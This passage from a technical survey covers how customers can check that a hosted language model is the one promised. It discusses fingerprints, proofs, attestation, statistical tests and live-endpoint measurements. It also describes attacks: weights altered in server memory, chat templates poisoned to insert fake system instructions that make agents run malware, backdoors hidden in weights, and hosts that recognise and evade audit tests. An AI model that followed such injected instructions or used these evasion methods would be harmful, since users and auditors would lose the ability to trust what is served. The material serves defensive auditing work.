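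*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this method in a real training project, where strangers' computers generated text for a model to learn from. Verification was up to 100 times as fast as generation. The organisers could save more time by checking only a random selection of batches, since contributors did not know which would be checked and lost their reward if they cheated.

A matching fingerprint does not prove that the model wrote the text. A dishonest host could write an answer with a cheap model and then run the finished text once through the expensive one to get the correct activations. So the verifier also has to check that the expensive model would plausibly have chosen those words. The validators in *INTELLECT-2* ran a separate check on sampling.

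*DiFR* (2025) describes a method that compares the tokens chosen by the host and the verifier. Software generates the randomness in a model's choice of tokens from a starting number called a seed. If the host and the verifier use the same seed and the same model, they should choose nearly the same tokens. With about 300 output tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model quantized to four bits from the original. A related method that uses compressed activations needed only two tokens.

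All these methods require the verifier to have the weights. Customers can therefore use these methods on a hosted open-weight model if they have hardware that can run the model or can pay somebody who does. If the weights are secret, the vendor would have to give an independent auditor access to them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) avoids this requirement. The host first commits to the weights and all the activations with hash trees. It then reveals the values along a path through the network, and the customer checks that they are consistent with each other and match the trees. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, committing to the activations took about 6 milliseconds and checking the proof took 12. The proof was 3.4 megabytes, much larger than a typical answer. Because this is a spot check, it could miss a small deviation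 elsewhere in the network. Every proof also reveals some of the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing anything about the weights. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a hash and prevents the vendor from switching to different weights later. The host turns the model's whole computation into a long system of equations and proves that it knows weights that satisfy the equations and match the commitment. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the host's hardware.

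The difficulty is the cost of making the proof. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. Costs have fallen a lot since then. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by their proving time per parameter and token, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second):

| System | Model tested | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
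|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion parameters | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

At these rates, a proof for 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 16 minutes with zkLLM and 15 to 24 seconds with *Sable*. Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor. The systems also prove slightly different things, because zkLLM approximates some of the model's functions while *Sable* reproduces every rounding step exactly.

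Proving an answer still takes much more processor time than producing it. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a graphics processor of the kind FlashProve used can do about 400 trillion operations a second on large batches, so answering takes about 0.005 picoseconds per parameter per token. FlashProve's proof therefore takes about 100 times as much processor time as the answer.

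A host could keep the cost down by proving only a random sample of its answers, picked by the customer. Proving 1 per cent would roughly double its computing costs. If the host secretly used a cheaper model for one request in 20, it would be asked for a proof it could not produce about once in every 2,000 requests, as long as it could not predict the customer's picks. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which is designed for commercial services, instead saves work within each proof by checking a random sample of the model's matrix multiplications. It fixes the weights when the vendor publishes the model, before anyone chooses what to check.

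*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and needs less than 4 kilobytes for each part of a layer, but it was tested only on layers up to 768 numbers wide. Layers in large language models are many thousands of numbers wide.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What a successful check shows | What the vendor or host must provide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine processor loaded software, and possibly weights, with the expected hashes | Suitable hardware, published hashes and an encrypted connection to the machine | Special hardware and upkeep of the list of hashes |
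| *TOPLOC* | The model's activations for this text match the expected ones | A fingerprint with each answer, and weights for the verifier | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and a fast second run of the model |
| Comparing tokens, as in *DiFR* | The expected model would have chosen nearly the same words | The seed, and weights for the verifier | A second run of the model on a few hundred tokens |
| Revealing a path through the network | A sample of the computation matches the committed weights | A commitment, and some weights and activations | 3.4 megabytes per proof |
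| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | A commitment and a proof | About 100 times the computation of the answer itself |

Each of these methods requires the vendor's or host's cooperation, except token comparison in some cases. A customer can sometimes compare tokens without help if the host of an open-weight model already lets customers set the seed.

### Altering weights in memory

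A model's files can pass every check even when the copy in the server's memory has been altered. In October 2026, the US security company Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

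An attacker can read and rewrite a server's memory if certain security settings are off and the attacker has network access to either its data processing unit or its baseboard management controller. A data processing unit handles traffic and other tasks in a data centre, and a baseboard management controller is a small computer that lets staff manage a server remotely. The attack takes less than a minute. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a model write insecure code.

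NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were hypothetical and not new to the industry, and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one said the attack was essentially the same as others that access memory directly. Eclypsium has a commercial interest because it sells protection against this kind of threat, but attackers do exploit management controllers. According to Cybersecurity News, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a management controller flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025.

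Hashing files before loading them cannot detect this attack, because the files on disk never change. *Sentry* also assumes that any tampering happens before the model reaches the graphics processor's memory. A host could hash the weights in memory repeatedly, though an attacker with full control of the machine might interfere with the check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some services combine models, adapters (small sets of extra weights) and prompt templates while they run, so there may be no single fixed file to compare with. A zero-knowledge proof would fail if the altered weights did not match the commitment. Activation fingerprints might also reveal the change, but if it affected only rare requests, the verifier would have to check one of those requests.

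Attackers can also damage weights without write access to them. In the GPUHammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a graphics processor's memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. One flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 655. According to Eclypsium, researchers used this attack on an NVIDIA A6000 to reduce a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. The attacker has to run a program on the same graphics processor, so the danger is greatest where customers share hardware. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits. A fall to 1 per cent would be obvious to the model's users, whereas Eclypsium's own attack could leave most answers unchanged.

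Trusted hardware should block many attacks that come through the server's other components, but it is vulnerable to people who can open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that monitors the traffic between a processor and its memory with a device costing less than $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel systems, and someone with such a key can forge a statement that a machine is running protected software. On AMD systems, they recovered signing keys that belonged to software inside the protected environment, but not AMD's own attestation key. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products. A host that runs its own data centre could carry out this attack undisturbed, so a customer who worries that the host may cheat should find out who has physical access to the servers.

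## Statistical tests for a changed model behind an API

Most customers of a hosted model get neither attestation nor proofs from the host, so they can only examine its answers. Suppose the energy supplier tested its complaint model in March and wants to know in June whether the host still runs the same one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The customer chooses some prompts and collects a sample of answers to them in both months. P is the distribution of answers in March, meaning the probability of every possible answer to each prompt, and Q is the distribution in June. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the test rejects it if the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

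The customer can also get P by running its own copy of the model, which requires the weights. If the host was already running the wrong model in March, its March and June answers would agree, but a comparison with the customer's copy could still reveal the substitution.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, called a logit, and the software picks that token with probability e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T). T is the temperature, which the customer can often set. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so a temperature of 0 should always give the same answer.

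A hosted model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can therefore change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, because it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size varies with the server's load and affects the order in which it adds numbers. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models answer inconsistently. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

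LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 50 trials with a popular serving program, in which a model with eight billion parameters gave three or four different outputs to the same prompt as the batch size varied, and up to 18 in a harder test. A deterministic mode gave the same output every time but slowed the program by 34 per cent on average, so a commercial host has a reason to leave it off. Hardware also affects outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

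To detect a change in a model between March and June, a customer has to test whether the June answers differ from the March answers by more than the March answers differ from each other. Checking whether two answers are identical isn't enough, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

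MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from P to the same prompt, q and q′ are two answers from Q, k measures how similar two answers are, and E means the average. If P and Q are the same, answers are as similar across the two samples as within them, and the terms cancel.

Suppose the complaint model answers with one word, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. In March the model called one complaint urgent 80 per cent of the time, and in June 60 per cent. Two March answers match with probability 0.68, two June answers with probability 0.52, and a March answer and a June answer with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. *AgentProv* (2026) uses exact matching like this to compare how often an agent picks each of its tools.

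Long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. The customer can use a permutation test to decide whether the resulting MMD is large. The test mixes the March and June answers, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. If the model has not changed, the labels "March" and "June" are arbitrary, so the real MMD should be typical of those from the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one. The customer raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5 per cent, which is the test's false-alarm rate.

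In controlled experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, collected an average of ten answers to each and tested at the 5 per cent level. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked versions, but was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected a small amount of fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia. It always detected a model from a different family, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75 per cent of the time.

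### Comparing probabilities

Text omits most of the information in a model's output, since it shows which token was picked but not how probable the others were. Some hosts also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the top few tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that 23 per cent of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 hosts, returned them.

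The method sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests a single token of output and records the log-probabilities. It repeats this several times before and after the suspected change, and averages the values for each token i. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages over all n tokens that appeared:

S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value in that list, because its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then gives a p-value for S. An arbitrary one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

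The same team built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered variants of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The team applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants in total. They compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a simple exam of 100 algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

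| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra exam overlap a lot, so the difference in cost is much more convincing than the difference in accuracy. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours.

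Log-probability tracking was far more sensitive to deleted weights than the other two methods. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra exam required one in 16 to be deleted and model equality testing required half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and changes the model hundreds or thousands of times less than ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange contains only models with altered weights, so these scores don't show how well the methods detect a new system prompt or filter.

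### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next output.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and the temperature is 0.01, so the software picks each half the time. If a change to the model raises one logit by 0.05, the software picks that token 99.3 per cent of the time, and a customer can notice the change after a few requests. If one token's logit were already 1 higher than the other's, the software would pick that token almost every time with or without the change, so the customer would not notice it.

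Their main theorem makes this precise. It concerns the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. For a prompt with only two candidate tokens, their formula reduces to:

SNR² = p(1 − p)g² / T²

Here p is the probability of one of the two tokens, and g is how fast the change moves the gap between their logits. As T approaches 0, the factor 1/T² grows. If one token has the higher logit, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero and the change becomes undetectable. If the tokens are tied, p stays at one half and the ratio grows without limit. The theorem shows that the same holds for any number of tokens and almost every direction of change.

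Rounding produces some exact ties, which should otherwise almost never occur, and busy servers are inconsistent enough that near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those whose answers differ. Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 76 per cent of them, or 78 per cent if they also paid for models to reason before answering.

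The customer then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a reference, and three times at every later check. Three samples of one input would be unreliable, because when two tokens are equally likely, all three samples match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is only about one in a thousand, so B3IT averages the differences over the inputs.

On a larger version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with full hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best rival text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. But border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so the customer has to search for new ones after a real change. B3IT also fails if the host hides the model's reasoning, because the customer then can't see the first token.

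### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

A customer who compares a host with its own copy of a model must also allow for honest differences between the two.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the host once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. It scores every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds the position of the host's answer among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. The rank-based test usually detected four-bit quantization better than the MMD test did, but both were nearly useless against eight-bit versions of two of the three models. On a real host, the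 MMD test flagged a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model only 21 per cent of the time.

A missing space is easy to correct, but hosts also choose temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, therefore tests a broader null hypothesis, that the promised model produced the answers under some honest combination of settings. It is designed to catch partial substitution, and it works in four steps:

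1. **Score each answer.** The customer runs the answer through its own copy of the promised model. The surprisal s of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance. The score of the whole answer is z(T) = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²), summed over its tokens, so a high score means that the promised model would have been unlikely to write it.
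2. **Align the temperature.** The customer calculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which they add up to nearly zero. This cancels most of the effect of the host's settings, which shift all the answers together.
3. **Count the outliers.** The customer counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** The customer generates answers under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings and finds the count that each exceeds at most 5 per cent of the time. The highest of these counts is the threshold.

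If the scores followed a normal distribution, an average of 0.27 out of 200 honest answers would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 such answers, because some honest settings produce more outliers. If a host substitutes another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests, roughly a quarter to a half of the 20 or so substituted answers must score above 3 for the test to detect the change.

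On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. The researchers measured power by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers they generated from the promised model. The table shows the power when the promised model was Qwen3.8-27B, the customer sent 200 requests and the host used a substitute model for 10 per cent of them.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Long answers, host's default settings |
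|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (the previous version), from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

When the promised model was Gemma-4-31B, the test's power was at least 89 per cent for every substitute. The test failed completely to detect the previous version of Qwen on the developer's platform. Raising the substitution rate to 25 per cent and doubling the number of requests still gave a power of only 7 per cent. The test detected the same old model much more easily when another host served it, so the developer's default settings probably made the model's answers look more typical.

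The choice of honest settings strongly affects the results. When the researchers left out the penalties for repeated words, the test on short answers wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27 per cent of the time. A more tolerant test also misses more changed models. With the same allowances and number of requests, the MMD and rank-based tests had no power against the closest substitutes. *API-TAIL* passed nearly all four-bit versions on short answers, so a customer who considers heavy compression a breach of contract needs another test.

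The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both require the weights. For a closed model, a customer checking a reseller can use a trusted endpoint, such as the developer's own, as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model reliably gets wrong. The test caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints, but 16 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. In simulations of partial substitution, the test caught 95 per cent of hosts that swapped the model on 15 per cent of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports an average power of 85 per cent against 30 per cent substitution, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent, for pairs of models that differed enough to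 tell apart.

### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is far too high for a monitor that runs all the time, though it may be acceptable for a single audit. A year has 8,760 hours, so hourly tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about 438 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. To expect only one, the customer would have to test at a level of about 0.01 per cent. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't measure a p-value that small, so the customer would need many more shuffles.

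*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general solution. The monitor updates a statistic W after each observation and raises an alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

On live endpoints, log-probability tracking used a much stricter rule than in its benchmark. Every hour, it compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24, and it reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule probably misses many of the tiny changes that the method detected in TinyChange. Chauvin and colleagues required a shift on the border inputs to last at least four days.

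*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that uses e-values to combine evidence of a change over time. If the model has not changed, the chance that the combined e-value ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5 per cent, however many times the customer checks. In tests with hourly checks, the monitor detected a new model version, a different serving program and eight-bit quantization at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

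### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the answers changed, but not why. The host may have substituted a cheaper model, an intruder may have tampered with the system prompt, or a technician may have replaced a broken server. After the fingerprint monitor flagged one endpoint, its host confirmed that a broken server had been replaced. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most of these tests are designed to tell one model from another, but that an endpoint can also vary while the host believes it is serving the same model.

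An alarm also doesn't show whether the answers became worse. Harmless-looking maintenance, such as changing the serving program, can affect accuracy a lot or hardly at all. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware with different serving programs. One model's score on school mathematics problems ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 per cent, while another's varied by only 0.09 percentage points. A test sensitive enough to detect a change of serving program would raise an alarm in both cases.

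To find out whether quality fell, the customer can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and ask them again after each alarm. Suppose the energy supplier has 500 labelled complaints, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 90 to 87 per cent. If the supplier treats the two results as separate samples, a 3-point difference could easily be chance. Comparing the answers complaint by complaint is more informative. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

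An average can still hide a serious problem. If 20 of the 500 complaints concern gas leaks and the model starts getting half of them wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared several model versions and found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal failures that overall scores miss. They say that setting reliable pass marks for a system whose answers vary is an open problem.

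Running such questions continuously is expensive. A project that tested five models four times a day on a general benchmark stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Running a cheap monitor and asking the full set of questions only after an alarm costs much less, but it will miss a fall in quality that doesn't set off the alarm.

### Hosts that recognise the test

All these tests assume that the host treats test requests like any others. A dishonest host that recognises them can send them to the promised model or return stored answers, and use the cheaper model for all other requests.

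The cheapest tests are also the easiest to recognise. Few real customers send the letter "x" every hour and request one token, and B3IT's prompts are almost as easy to recognise. Model equality testing may also stand out because it repeats the same prompts many times. A host can also make testing harder unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. At the benchmark's prices, this would raise the yearly cost of log-probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70.

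The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* are harder to spot because they use ordinary prompts and need only one answer per prompt from the host. In principle, a customer could apply *API-TAIL* to its real requests, so the host would have no separate test traffic to recognise. Fang and colleagues can replace their factual questions with new ones, so a host can't rely on a fixed list of questions to detect the test. But Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a host that knows exactly how it works. Such a host could use the cheaper model only for prompts on which the two models give similar answers.

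If an intruder adds a backdoor by fine-tuning a hosted model, a sensitive monitor may detect the shift in the model's probabilities even if the customer doesn't know the trigger. But these tests can't detect a backdoor that leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, like the signature construction of 2022. Attestation that covers the weights and the software can still reveal such a change.

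## Measurements of public model repositories and live endpoints

On 26 November 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Two attackers had published them in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer.

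A GGUF file begins with a table that lists where the weights are stored. Software loading the model reads only the table and the weights, so a program hidden after the weights doesn't affect the model or cause a warning. One attacker hid a Windows program for controlling the user's computer at the end of two model files advertised as uncensored. On the day of the scan, the attacker also rewrote the models' chat templates, which format each conversation before the model reads it. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that unpacks and starts the hidden program.

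The other attacker's three models targeted agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. The total reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because one person can download a model several times, and anyone who downloaded the first attacker's models before 26 November got the hidden program without the command that unpacks it. Chatting with these models does not infect a computer unless the user also runs the command, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report.

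### Why the totals differ

Other scans of Hugging Face have produced totals from about ten to more than 50,000, mainly because they counted different things. The security company JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*, these models contained code that could steal passwords, run malicious programs or take over a computer. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Its total is higher because its scanner flags any code that a model file could run, whatever the code is for.

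Much of this code is in pickle files, an older format that can run code as soon as a user loads the model. *PickleBall* (2025) found pickle files in about 45 per cent of popular repositories. *DITTO* (2026) found them in only 9.3 per cent of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face's scanner had checked 8,859 of the files that *DITTO* examined and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

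| Source | What the count includes | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Düzgün, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models online at the time of the scan | 5 in 3.27 million repositories |
| *DITTO*, October 2026 | Files in popular new repositories that Hugging Face labels unsafe | 21 of 8,859 files |
| JFrog, May 2026 | Models with malicious code | 495 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 in 1.41 million repositories |

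Even one company's count of malicious models depends on how it defines "malicious". In 2024, JFrog flagged about 100 models but considered only 10 "truly malicious", according to Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face*. Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations that an attack was possible.

Hugging Face removes malicious models when researchers report them, so a scan on a single day finds fewer than a company counts over months.

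Scanners also disagree about the same models. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's scanner had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Buyers who use other repositories may get no such warnings. In 2025, Hugging Face was the only major repository with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

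These totals cannot be used to estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights. The scanners look for code and suspicious instructions, but a backdoor like the one ProjectDiscovery planted in an abliterated model consists only of unusual weights, so a model with one would pass all these scans.

### What else file scanners miss

Attackers can also hide ordinary malware from scanners. In one of the five models, about half a megabyte of filler followed the hidden program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes of the file would miss it. In another, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents attackers from appending programs this way because its software rejects files with extra data at the end. But Safetensors models also come with chat templates, which an attacker can poison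 in the same way.

The malware is often hosted outside Hugging Face. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI model's page that told users to run a setup script. The script fetched a command from another website and used it to download a program that steals passwords. The attackers could change the command at any time without editing the repository, so a scan of the model's files would have missed the malware. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, roughly 100 times as many as Düzgün's five models together, but the attackers probably inflated this number to make the repository look trustworthy.

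A few days after Düzgün's scan, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages and 201 model repositories advertising Roblox cheats. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the pages led visitors through other sites to malware, and some of the repositories were empty. Counting these pages and repositories as malicious models would make Düzgün's total about 40 times as large, even though a model repository need not contain a working model.

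### How many models have signatures

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (signed edits to a repository) in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site's own label marking a signature as valid.

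These figures predate the OMS standard, which NVIDIA now uses for every model in its catalogue. Newer counts for Hugging Face are hard to find.

### Changes behind live endpoints

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports the longest-running measurements of hosted models. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints at ten hosts for more than four months in 2025, collected over 1.7 million responses, and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives the combined monitoring time for each host because they monitored some endpoints for longer than others.

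| Host | Endpoints | Combined monitoring time in years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, only partly because they made up most of the sample. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure service had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 at the other hosts. The team found no changes at OpenAI. At the higher rate, it would have expected about seven, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the true rate at OpenAI could still be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The team did detect a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure.

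The team could not confirm the changes independently. In June and July 2025, it asked some of the hosts about the changes it had found so far. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the study counted them twice.

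Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT, their method based on nearly tied tokens, to monitor a different set of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They searched the 131 endpoints described earlier only for suitable prompts. They found eight lasting changes in the monitored endpoints, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the overall rate in the earlier study, but 23 days is a short period and the two methods have different alarm thresholds.

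The public changelog of the host Together AI confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the host began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Customers could learn of this from the changelog but not from the model's name. Two other changes, both to the same DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements.

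Both studies looked for changes over time, so they would miss a host that served the wrong model from the start. Gao and colleagues tested for this in summer 2024 by comparing 31 endpoints at nine hosts with the weights Meta had published for four Llama models. Eleven endpoints, or 35 per cent, gave significantly different answers. Perplexity failed with all four models, Amazon with three, Groq with two, and Fireworks and Replicate with one each. Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale passed every test. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, but the team did not share the results with any host before publication.

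Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia task, the output of Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version gave less varied text, which could result from different settings or a different model. On programming questions, larger differences in the text were moderately correlated with larger differences in accuracy.

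A failure therefore doesn't prove substitution or lower quality, especially since a later study found that a missing space could cause a failure on the same test. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed methods that could alter the answers. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization but passed every test. These results are two years old, so they are poor evidence of how the hosts behave now.

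### What a model's name refers to

When an organisation publishes a test of a hosted model, it usually identifies the model by name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (May 2026) distinguish this name from the serving configuration it reaches. They write the relationship as

r(i; c) = s

Here i is the name, c is the context of use, such as the date, account or region, and s is the configuration that responds to the request. A name is a stable reference over a set of contexts if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. Unlike a file's hash, which is stable by design, a model's name is stable only if the host keeps it pointing to the same configuration.

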